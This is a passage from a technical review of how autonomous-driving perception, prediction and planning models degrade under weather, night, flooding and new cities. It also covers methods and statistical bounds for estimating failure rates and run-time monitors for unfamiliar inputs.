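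The three are hard to separate in recorded data because the streets usually change along with the weather, as they did in the *Shifts* experiments. A simulator can vary one thing at a time, as in the VISTA experiments described in a later section.

### Night and bad weather in real images

Much of the evidence from real images concerns semantic segmentation, the pixel labelling described earlier. The usual score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The intersection over union for one class, such as "person", is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labeller marked as that class, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. A network that marks a whole pedestrian plus an equal area of background scores 50 out of 100 for that class. The mIoU is the average over all classes. With 19 classes, a network that is perfect on two and scores zero on the others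 has an mIoU of 10.5.

In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker trained one network on Cityscapes, which contains daytime street images taken in good conditions, and another of the same design on ACDC, which contains images taken at night or in snow, rain or fog. They tested both on two sets of night images that neither had trained on.

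| Training images | Dark Zurich (mIoU) | Nighttime Driving (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear days | 11.46 | 19.17 |
| ACDC, adverse conditions | 50.56 | 55.84 |

Both networks received the same dark images, so the images contained enough information for a score above 50, but the Cityscapes network could not use it. The main problem was its training distribution rather than the lack of light. The size of the gap is less certain, because ACDC and both night collections come from one research group in Zurich, and familiar cameras or streets may also have helped the ACDC network.

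Results on SHIFT, a simulated dataset, give a rough idea of how much rain, fog or darkness lowers a network's score even when it has trained for that condition. Muralidhara and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition and tested each one on its own condition. The scores were 83.6 by day, 84.1 in rain, 78.5 in fog and 77.8 at night. The night score was about six points below the day score, a much smaller gap than the 39 points between the two networks on Dark Zurich. Simulated night images may lack some of the grain and glare of real ones, so the loss on real images could be larger.

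Further training on bad weather can also make a network worse in clear weather. When Muralidhara and colleagues continued training the Cityscapes network on ACDC alone, its score on clear days fell from 61.5 to 41.6. A network trained on both collections at once scored 62.0 on clear days and 61.4 in adverse conditions, about as well as the networks specialized for each. A company that updated its model every winter with only winter recordings could therefore make it worse in summer.

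That network's design is old, and newer ones lose less. Fan, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing*, tested two designs on ACDC after training on Cityscapes alone. The older design, ResNet-101, scored 42.3, and a larger, more recent transformer, MiT-B5, scored 56.4. The transformer scored higher on most classes, including people (56.7, up from 41.5) and buses (70.2, up from 29.7). Its score for road barely moved, from 79.7 to 79.9. Its score for riders, meaning cyclists and motorcyclists, rose from 8.7 to only 26.6, so even the better network mislabelled most of the pixels of some of the most vulnerable people on the road.

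The average can also improve while the score for a class like riders does not. Fan and colleagues combined three ResNet-101 networks trained on different datasets and refined them on unlabeled ACDC images. The resulting network scored 52.8 mIoU, 10.5 points above the one trained on Cityscapes alone. Its score rose from 68 to 92 for sky and from 58 to 79 for buildings, but fell from 8.7 to 8.0 for riders. Identifying riders matters far more for planning than identifying sky, but mIoU gives the two classes equal weight.

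Scores on a weather benchmark can also reflect differences between countries. The ResNet-101 network trained on BDD100K, a collection of American dashboard recordings, scored 41.7 mIoU on ACDC, slightly below the one trained on Cityscapes. On the class "train", which includes trams, it scored 3.9 against 52.3, which lowered its mIoU by about 2.5 points. It averaged about two points higher on the other 18 classes. Trams are common in Zurich and rare in American recordings, so part of its low score comes from the change of country.

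### Lidar in real fog and snow

A commercial lidar looks for peaks in the returning light and typically reports only the two or three strongest for each ray. This filtering relies on the object's echo being among the strongest, an assumption that fails in fog.

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often an object's echo is still among the strongest peaks in a lidar's returning signal when there is fog. They built a lidar that saves the full signal, placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m away in a car park, and released artificial fog in front of them. A recording without fog showed where each ray's true echo should be. In the hardest recordings, where the object's echo averaged less than 40% of its clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the rays that hit an object, and among the two strongest for 25.5%. In moderate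 fog the shares were 65.8% and 53.4%.

A detector that receives only the reported points can't learn to recover an echo that the lidar has discarded. But losing 65% of the rays doesn't mean that the detector misses 65% of the cars. At 15 m, nearly 8,000 of this sensor's rays hit the back of a car, so about 2,700 good ones would remain. At 100 m, fewer than 200 hit it, and the longer path through the fog would weaken more of them. The experiment included no vehicles at that distance, and machine-made fog forms denser patches than most natural fog, so the percentages don't apply directly to a foggy motorway.

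Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors, trained only on KITTI's clear German weather, on two winter datasets, one Canadian and one American. Surprisingly, accuracy rose as the snow got heavier. The American dataset, WADS-3D, comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. In its 4,100 labelled frames, snowflakes make up an average of 9% of the points and at most 28%.

On WADS-3D, Yang and Bos found that detection accuracy rose from light to heavy snow, even though the flakes reduced it. Removing the flakes with a filter improved accuracy by an average of 6.72%, but the rise remained, which points to some other difference between the frames. The cars in the heavy-snow frames had more lidar points on them. Whether a detector found a car depended mostly on the car's distance and number of points, and hardly at all on snowfall intensity. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger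 and replaces shiny paint with a surface that reflects light in all directions, but they have not yet tested this.

The comparison covers only light to heavy snow, so it would not reveal a large drop between clear weather and light snow. Yang and Bos also describe an earlier evaluation that reported losses of up to 50% in heavy snow. That evaluation pooled four datasets recorded with different lidars, so part of the loss may come from differences between the sensors.

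Filtering out the flakes gained almost nothing on the Canadian dataset, CADC. Yang and Bos attribute this to its lighter snow and coarser lidar. Another possible reason is that they had first trained the detectors further on half of CADC, with the flakes removed, because its lidar has 32 beams instead of 64. Those detectors had thus already been trained on the local sensor, cars and snow-covered streets, while the detectors tested in Michigan had no such local training. This may have made the detectors used on CADC less sensitive to the remaining flakes.

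In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), adding some real winter recordings from CADC to clear-weather training data greatly improved detection of cars, pedestrians and trucks in snow. If the test scenes also came from CADC, some of that gain comes from the model having trained on data from the same sensor.

### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has driven mostly in warm cities. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a method for snow that starts with collecting data from real winter driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The software learns to tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart, and the car slows down and adjusts its braking when it measures less grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Waymo then tests in simulation and on closed courses, where engineers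 can make a car lose traction on purpose, and sets rules for when the cars may operate in each city.

In the terms of the table above, recognising ice deals with a change in appearance, and adjusting the braking deals with a change in the correct action. Waymo also mentions adapting to blocked roads and detours and taking cues from other road users, which deal with changes in the street. Heated sensors reduce the appearance shift before it reaches the model, which training cannot do when a lens is covered.

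Winter driving data are scarce, however. In October 2025 Waymo reported tens of thousands of miles in snow and over 100 million fully autonomous miles in total, so snow accounted for less than 0.1% of the distance if the two figures are comparable. According to an interview reposted as *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer winter conditions make up a fraction of a percent. If the training loss were a plain average over recordings, such conditions would contribute very little to it, although Waymo can give them more weight or add simulated examples.

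Waymo tested in several snowy cities in the winter of 2025–26 and released footage from six locations, including Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. Hunt (2026) describes the Philadelphia drive as taking place on a freshly ploughed street. Waymo told her that it was learning how each city responds to snow, for example through road closures, and refining where riders get in and out when snowbanks line the kerb. These structural changes differ between cities with the same weather.

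Waymo (2026) announced in February that fully autonomous operation would begin with its sixth-generation system, which it designed partly for extreme winter weather. The new vehicle, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, while the older Jaguar has 29 cameras (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*). Waymo launched its service in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing in snow in late November (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Waymo's accounts of its winter tests include miles and methods but no error rate in snow, so they do not show how close it is to its goal.

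### Robotaxis in flood water

Water caused Waymo more trouble in 2026 than snow did. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected "potentially untraversable" flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because they all ran the affected software, but the filing describes only this one event.

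On the same day, Waymo used weather-based restrictions and map changes to bar its cars from more places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It called this an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report.

The interim remedy did not prevent a second incident. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour and several Waymo cars had trouble. Waymo told AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. One rider said her car first got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church car park. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she told a television station the car had passed one pool and then did not slow as much as she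 expected before hitting another. Waymo said only one car needed recovery. It suspended service in Atlanta for a week and paused it in four Texas cities.

In San Francisco on 18 November, the cars mostly made the opposite error. About 59 mm of rain fell downtown, the most for that date since 1918. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The mayor counted at least five stranded Waymo cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote operators moved her car to the right-hand lane. Waymo had already reduced its fleet that morning because of the forecast.

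The fault could lie in how the system perceived the water, in the planner's decision, or in the company's rules about when and where the cars may drive.

The San Antonio filing is evidence against a simple failure of perception, since the car did detect the water. But detecting water is easier than measuring its depth. The surface reflects light and hides the road, so a 5 cm puddle and a 50 cm flood can look almost the same from a distance. The same image can therefore call for different actions, as with the differing rules on red lights. The car needs other information, such as a map of low-lying roads, recent rainfall or the behaviour of the cars in front. Waymo's interim remedy adds some of this information at the fleet level.

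When the depth is uncertain, the planner has to weigh two risks. Let p be the chance that the water is too deep, C the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping in the road. Driving on is the better choice only if

p · C < S

If entering deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever p exceeds 2%. Stopping on a fast road also risks a rear-end collision, which raises S and favors continuing. That could explain why Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, although the company has not said so. A planner with a badly chosen ratio could slow down and continue even when perception is correct. Changing the ratio to avoid entering floods, as happened in San Antonio, would lead to more blocked lanes, as happened in San Francisco. A better estimate of depth would reduce both errors.

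Waymo's operating rules failed in Atlanta because its monitoring relied partly on official alerts, and the streets flooded before the alerts came. The Next Web concludes that the system therefore had no signal to act on. That explains why the cars were on the road, but not why one of them drove into a pool of water that its sensors had a chance to detect.

The public record doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault. In the recall filing, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. Its logs could identify the cause for each car. Perception was at fault if the software estimated 5 cm of water where there were 50, and the planner was at fault if the software estimated 50 cm and the car continued. The San Francisco stops are harder to judge even with logs, because a car may be right to stop before water of unknown depth but do so in the wrong place. It is also unknown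 whether changes made after the recall contributed to those stops.

The sixth-generation system may not solve the problem by itself. According to the Los Angeles Times report on the Ojai, it is intended to fix the flooding fault, but the recall covers both the fifth- and sixth-generation software. On 23 November Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. Such a pause prevents both kinds of error, but it also stops the fleet from recording new examples of the floods its software handles poorly.

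## Predicting performance in conditions not yet tested

Before a company lets its cars drive through storms or launches them in a new city, it needs to estimate how often the model will fail in those conditions from how it has performed elsewhere. If the new conditions are a different mix of old ones, the company can calculate this from the failure rates already measured. The estimate is much less certain if the new conditions include something the model has never encountered.

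### Reweighting known conditions

Suppose a driving model fails on 1% of trips in dry weather and on 6% in rain. On a test set with 10% rainy trips, its failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.5%. In a city where 40% of trips are rainy, the same two rates give 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%, or 3.0%. The general rule is

expected failure rate = Σ q(c) · r(c)

where r(c) is the measured failure rate in condition c and q(c) is that condition's share of trips in the new place. Weather records, traffic counts and maps supply q(c), so nobody has to drive there first.

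The rule assumes that the 6% figure for rain holds everywhere, which may be wrong if the test had drizzle and the new city has downpours. Finer categories help, but each one then contains fewer test trips. Five kinds of weather, four times of day and six kinds of road already make 120 combinations.

Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty about conditions that the test rarely covered. If the test had 1,000 trips, only 100 were rainy, so the 6% failure rate in rain is based on six failures. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for the original 1.5% estimate but about 1.0 point for the reweighted 3.0% estimate, because the imprecise rain rate has four times the weight.

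No one has measured the model's failure rate in snow. In a city where 55% of trips are dry, 40% rainy and 5% snowy, the dry and rainy trips contribute 2.95 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Snowy trips add between 0 and 5 points, depending on how many of them the model fails on, so the total lies between 2.95% and 7.95%. The operator can narrow that range by collecting data in snow, or by simulating snow if the simulator matches real roads. It can also stop the service when snow falls, which reduces snow's share of trips to zero.

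### A bound on the error in a new place

Learning theorists have looked for a limit on the error that doesn't require a measured rate. The best-known result goes by the name of the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. For a model h trained in place S and used in place T, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The errors ε are shares of wrong answers. The first term, ε_S(h), is the ordinary test error in the old place.

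The term ½ · d(S, T) measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can change between the two places. If two pedestrian detectors give different answers on 3% of images from Boston and 20% of images from Singapore, the difference for that pair is 0.17. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs of models that the training method could have produced, and it does not depend on labels.

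The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any one of these models could achieve. It is large when the same input has conflicting correct answers in the two places.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the model with the smallest combined error. In T, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement in T. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in S by at most ½ · d(S, T). In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

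The bound rarely gives a useful number. Computing λ requires labels from the new place, and nobody can search every pair of networks for the largest disagreement. A rough substitute for that search is to train a network to tell which city an image comes from. If it is right 95% of the time on equal numbers of images from each city, the middle term is about 2 × 0.95 − 1, or 0.9, for a sufficiently flexible class of models. With a test error of 2%, the error in the new city is then bounded by 92% plus λ. The middle term can also be large because of differences that don't make driving harder, such as palm trees in only one of the cities.

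In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) criticize such bounds in general for the same reason. The bounds limit how far accuracy can change, but the limits are wide and don't predict any trend within them.

*Lecture 2*, a set of slides by Tian (2024), gives a version that is more useful for seeing what we can learn from data. It splits the shift into a change in the inputs, called covariate shift, and a change in the right answer for a given input, called posterior drift (concept shift in the first section). Unlabelled recordings from a new city provide information about the change in inputs but none about the change in answers.

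### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Two countries could have identical junctions, cars, weather and cameras but differ in whether they allow right turns at a red light. A model trained where the turn is legal makes it whenever the road is clear.

Engineers now collect a million unlabelled images in each country. The two collections are statistically the same, and so are the model's outputs and confidence. Any failure rate estimated from these data must therefore be the same for both countries. If 10% of trips include such a turn and the model makes no other mistakes, the true failure rates are 0% and 10%. A single estimate must then be at least 5 percentage points off in one of the countries, however many unlabelled images the engineers collect.

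Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled data from the old place and unlabelled data from the new one are enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new place only if further assumptions determine the right answer for every new input. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best possible model.

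Adding the car's location to the input separates the two cases. But every input from the new country then contains a location missing from the training data, so the model's error rate there is unmeasured, as it was for snow.

The choice of assumption matters even when no traffic rule changes. Suppose a classifier labels every tall shape a pedestrian and every wide shape a cyclist. In the old city, half of these road users are pedestrians, and 90% of pedestrians and 30% of cyclists look tall, so 60% of all shapes are tall and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. In the new city, only 42% of shapes are tall.

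If this is a label shift, the share of cyclists has risen to 80% in the new city and the error rises to 26%. If it is a covariate shift, a tall shape is still a pedestrian 75% of the time and a wide one is still a cyclist 87.5% of the time, so the error falls to about 18%. Garg and colleagues give a more general example of the same conflict. The unlabelled shapes fit both explanations equally well, but a few hundred labelled ones would probably show which is correct.

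The wrong assumption can also harm training. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that reweighting the training examples to match unlabelled data from the new place can greatly increase the error in some cases.

### Estimators and the assumptions they need

Real shifts are seldom as difficult as the case of the two countries, so methods that estimate performance without labels from the new place are often fairly accurate. Researchers have developed most of these methods for image classifiers.

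Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from its confidence on images taken there. They first test the model on held-out images from the old place. If it is right on 90% of them, they find the confidence threshold that 90% of them exceed, say 0.7. If 82% of the images from the new place exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The estimate is accurate only if the share of images above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy in the new place.

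On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the best variant of the threshold method mispredicted accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, against 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. Its error was 7 to 18 points when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as a new breed of dog. A driving model would face a similar shift if three-wheeled taxis appeared in a city where taxis had been cars. If a turn is legal in one country and illegal in another, the model is just as confident about it in both, so the threshold method can't detect the difference.

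In "Accuracy on the Line", Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same data, tested each in the old and the new conditions, and plotted one accuracy against the other. After they applied the probit (the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution), which stretches the ends of the scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and for 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years.

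Such a line can be used to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions from its accuracy in the old ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for the new version of ImageNet. A classifier with 76% accuracy on the original has a probit of 0.706, so its predicted probit on the new version is 0.359, which corresponds to 64% accuracy.

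Drawing the line requires some labelled data from the new place, and the prediction works only if the new model falls on the line, which some models do not. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue images from their training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding simple random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern.

Instead of accuracy, Baek and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, which can be computed without labels. When plotting models' accuracy in the new conditions against their accuracy in the original ones gave a line, plotting agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For the new version of ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 66% accuracy for a network that scores 76% on the original, two points above the figure from true labels. If the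 agreement points scatter, as they did on the hospital images, that is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

The method needs networks to disagree more where they are wrong more often, and driving models may not do so. Five copies of the motion predictor in the *Shifts* experiments seemed to share most of the extra error they made in new cities. Every model trained in the country where the turn is legal would also make it in the country where it is illegal, so the models would agree perfectly on the mistake. The pattern also held only for neural networks, not for older kinds of classifier.

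The estimators above that need no labels rely on models trained on the same data, which may make the same errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a large general-purpose model such as CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from many sources. The method rescales CLIP's confidence to match the tested model's, then blends the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It uses the blend in place of the missing label and estimates the tested model's accuracy from how closely its predictions match the blend.

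This approach assumes that only the inputs have changed, and it works best when the general model and the tested model make different errors. Using a general model has so far brought only a small gain, with an average error of 6.53 percentage points against 6.72 for the next-best method. With a different general model, SigLIP, the average error was 7.32.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They counted an estimator as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking.

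| Shift | Effective estimators, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruption | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs with artificial corruption | 4 |
| Satellite images from later years | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from cameras in new places (two datasets) | 0 and 0 |
| Hair colour of faces, tested on blond men | 0 |

A shortcut can make an estimator inaccurate. In the face dataset, most blond people in the training pictures were women, so networks confidently classified blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues think the new backgrounds were easy because they mostly changed the inputs and left the correct labels unchanged. If so, these estimators should do better on appearance shifts than on structural ones, although the wildlife camera results show that a change of viewpoint alone can make them fail.

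A good ranking is also useful only for choosing among models. An operator cannot learn from it whether the best one fails on 1% of trips or 10%.

### Estimating lane detection

In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) applied several of these methods to lane detection, which many cars use to stay in their lane. The detector, CLRNet, had been trained on only one kind of scene, weather or time of day. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

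They also built their own estimator, LanePerf. In it, a small network learns to predict the F1 score from CLIP's description of the whole image and the detector's internal description of each lane it found. The network trains on labelled recordings from the familiar conditions, then predicts the score for unlabelled recordings of about 200 frames in other conditions. The last two columns give the average size of the error in these predictions.

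| Training condition (F1 there) | New condition | True F1 | Error, LanePerf | Error, average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential streets (0.60) | Highway | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.074 |
| | Suburbs | 0.57 | 0.102 | 0.122 |
| | Urban streets | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| | Car parks | 0.37 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Clear weather (0.61) | Cloudy | 0.55 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| | Overcast | 0.54 | 0.107 | 0.128 |
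| | Rain | 0.47 | 0.117 | 0.135 |
| | Fog | 0.63 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Daytime (0.63) | Night | 0.61 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| | Dawn or dusk | 0.56 | 0.118 | 0.145 |

Across all ten shifts, LanePerf's error averaged 0.117, and its ranking of the recordings correlated with the true ranking at 0.727. Average confidence, the simplest method, came next with 0.130 and 0.669. The confidence threshold that had done well on photographs had an error of 0.183. Wu and colleagues suspect that fitting a correction to the familiar conditions made the threshold less suitable for the new ones.

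LanePerf's average error of 0.117 is nearly as large as the 0.14 drop in the detector's true score in rain, so its estimate for a single recording could easily make a failure in rain look like normal performance. Errors in opposite directions would cancel over many recordings, but the average size of the errors doesn't show whether they go in both directions. If LanePerf systematically overestimates performance in rain, more recordings won't correct the error.

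LanePerf's clearest advantage is in scenes without detected lanes. When the car turns at a junction, the image may show no lanes, so an estimator that averages the confidence of detected lanes returns zero. LanePerf can still use the image. It performed worse at night, perhaps because CLIP extracts less information from dark images.

All the recordings come from one dataset. Wu and colleagues first tried to test across datasets, but the datasets labeled lanes differently. The results therefore cover changes of scene, weather and light, but do not show how LanePerf would perform in a country with different road markings.

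*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) estimates an object detector's performance partly from its confidence in the boxes it predicts, and tests these estimates on images with artificial corruptions of varying severity. Such corruptions were among the easier shifts for methods that estimate classifier performance, so good results on them may not carry over to a new city.

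### When the ranking at home misleads

In motion prediction, a model's accuracy abroad does not always have a straight-line relationship with its accuracy at home, so a company cannot assume that the model with the best score at home will also be the best abroad.

In *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao (2026) trained four predictors on Argoverse 2, a public dataset of 250,000 short traffic scenes, mostly from US cities, and tested them on data from Waymo. QCNet and Forecast-MAE are established designs, and EP-F and EP-Q are his own. To make the datasets comparable, he gave every model five seconds of history and a simplified map, and scored its predictions for the next 4.1 seconds. The table gives the average displacement error, in metres, of the path to which each model gave the highest probability.

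| Predictor | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Change | Trained and tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.902 | 1.315 | +45.8% | 0.823 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.989 | 1.744 | +76.3% | 0.889 |
| EP-F | 1.082 | 1.316 | +21.6% | 0.826 |
| EP-Q | 1.161 | 1.139 | −1.9% | 0.821 |

The errors of QCNet and Forecast-MAE differed by less than 10% on Argoverse 2, the dataset they were trained on, but on Waymo data Forecast-MAE's error was a third larger than QCNet's. QCNet was more accurate on both datasets. EP-Q, however, went from worst of the four models on Argoverse 2 to best on Waymo. When the score counted only the best of six predicted paths, QCNet kept a narrow lead over EP-Q on Waymo data (0.516 m against 0.530 m).

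EP-Q improved slightly after the move, but the Waymo scenes were easier in this test, as the last column suggests. When trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q did 39% worse than a copy trained on Waymo data. By the same comparison, QCNet and EP-F did about 60% worse, and Forecast-MAE did 96% worse. Some of this gap comes from the amount of data, since the Waymo training set is more than twice as large.

Part of the difference seems to come from how much weight each model gives the different road users in a scene during training. QCNet and EP-Q learn to predict all of them on equal terms, whereas Forecast-MAE and EP-F concentrate on one chosen road user. When Yao trained QCNet on the chosen road users alone, the move to Waymo raised its error at the end of the forecast by 1.80 m, compared with 1.07 m when it was trained on all of them.

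The other choice concerns noise. Yao's models describe each path as a smooth polynomial curve with a few coefficients, whereas the established designs use a long list of points. The curve can't follow the jitter in a recorded track, so it filters out much of the noise before the network learns anything. In this comparison, the models that filtered noise better also did better on new data, but the more flexible models were more accurate on data from the same source as the training data.

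In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) tested the other direction, from Waymo to Argoverse 2. They expected models trained on the larger Waymo dataset to transfer better, but most transferred worse. In the dissertation's version of this test, QCNet's error rose by 102% on Argoverse 2, Forecast-MAE's by 82% and EP-Q's by 78%. QCNet's error had risen less than Forecast-MAE's in the first direction but rose more in this one, though memory limits had forced Yao to train QCNet on simplified Waymo scenes. EP-Q again had the smallest error on the unfamiliar data.

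Yao offers several possible reasons for the poor transfer. The Waymo tracks contain less noise, so models trained on them had less exposure to it. Lengthening the history in the Waymo scenes may have moved the difficult manoeuvres out of the part that models had to predict. He also kept settings that other researchers had tuned for Argoverse 2. No controlled test has yet checked any of these explanations.

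The performance lost in one move is also a poor predictor of the performance lost in another. *COTTA* (2026) cites a drop of 20 to 30%, on a somewhat different measure, for models moved from Argoverse 2 to nuScenes. When choosing a model, it is safer to train each candidate on all cities but one, test it on the city left out, and repeat this for every city. Even then, the average can hide a very low score in one city, as it did for PLUTO in Sindelfingen.

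### Rare failures

Serious failures are so infrequent that a test may contain none. If a model fails on each trip with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p ≤ 3 / n

After 3,000 trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or one trip in a thousand, at 95% confidence. A single failure in those trips would raise this upper bound to about 0.16% (4.7/n, where n is the number of trips).

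It therefore takes a long time to prove that a fleet is safe. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show at this level of confidence that it is safer. That is roughly two and a half times the distance Waymo reported in October 2025. A major software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because a different model drove them.

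The trips also have to be independent. A ten-second clip may contain 100 frames, but they all show the same scene, so it counts as one trial or slightly more. A storm that strands five cars in an afternoon is likewise closer to one event than to five.

Most importantly for a new place, the bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 failure-free trips were in rain. Those 30 trips alone are compatible with a failure rate in rain of up to 9.5%. In a city where 40% of trips are in rain, the same record is therefore compatible with an overall failure rate of up to 3.8%, which is 38 times the bound for the original city.

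### From one city to the next

Millions of miles in one city make the estimate for that city precise, but they are still only one example of a city. To judge how often launches go badly, it makes sense to count launches rather than miles. If an operator has entered five cities without a serious surprise, the 95% upper bound on the share of cities with such a surprise is 45%. This uses the exact formula because the 3/n rule is too crude for so few cities. Wayve drove in about 13 cities from which it had no recordings. Even if all of those drives had gone well, it could still meet a serious surprise in as many as 21% of similar cities. The bound also assumes that future cities resemble past ones, but companies tend to start with the easy ones.

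An operator can do better than this by using what it knows about the new city. The model probably fails about as often on dry motorways with familiar markings there as it does at home. For those conditions the operator can reuse its measured failure rates, reweighted for the new city, so it has fewer conditions to test locally.

The operator can then check the forecast with a modest number of supervised trips. Suppose reweighting predicts a failure rate of 3.0%, counting a fairly common event, such as a takeover by the safety driver, as a failure. The operator should see about six failures in 200 trips. If the forecast were right, eleven or more would occur only about 4% of the time, so seeing that many would be good evidence that something in the new city differs from what the model learned. If the true rate were 6%, this check would detect the discrepancy about two times in three, and more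 trips would make it more sensitive.

A check on 200 trips works for frequent failures and frequent conditions. If flooded roads affect one trip in 10,000, the sample has only a 2% chance of including one.

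## Recognising unfamiliar conditions while driving

Trial drives in a new city are unlikely to include a flood, so the car has to recognise some unfamiliar conditions as it meets them. Engineers do this with a run-time monitor, a program that checks the driving model's inputs, internal signals or outputs during the drive and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

Recognising unfamiliar conditions raises three separate questions: whether an input is unlike the training data, whether the model is about to make a mistake, and what the car should do. Answering one often does not answer the others.

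| Situation | Unlike the training data? | Model about to be wrong? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new video billboard beside the road | Yes | No | Drive on |
| A familiar-looking junction where turning right on red is illegal | No | Yes | Apply the local rule |
| Deep water across the road | Yes | Probably | Stop before it |
| A parked van that may hide a pedestrian | No | Possibly | Slow down |

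The billboard changes thousands of pixels but not the correct action, so a car that braked for it would only endanger the driver behind. No comparison with the training images would flag the junction as unfamiliar.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose separate monitors for such cases. Their example is an aircraft that finds the runway by camera. One monitor checks that conditions lie within the operational design domain, another compares the input with the training data, and another checks the model's own signals and outputs for signs of failure. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had argued that safety depends on catching wrong outputs. In their experiments, the monitor that best detected unfamiliar inputs was not reliably the best at catching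 errors.

Many monitors measure only a stand-in for unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that common methods use either the model's uncertainty or the input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation. A model can be uncertain about a pedestrian at dusk even when such scenes are familiar from training, and it can confidently label an unfamiliar three-wheeled taxi as a car. They find that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

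### Uncertainty from noise and from ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. For a given reading of the partly hidden car, the true lengths in the training city vary around the detector's estimate with a standard deviation of 0.27 m, which a detector can learn to report. More recordings won't reduce this uncertainty, but a better sensor will. The Oxford research group OATML's post *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) gives the example of a junction where left and right are equally good until the driver knows the destination.

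Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so adding relevant recordings reduces it. The 12 m bus caused this kind of uncertainty because the training recordings contained only cars.

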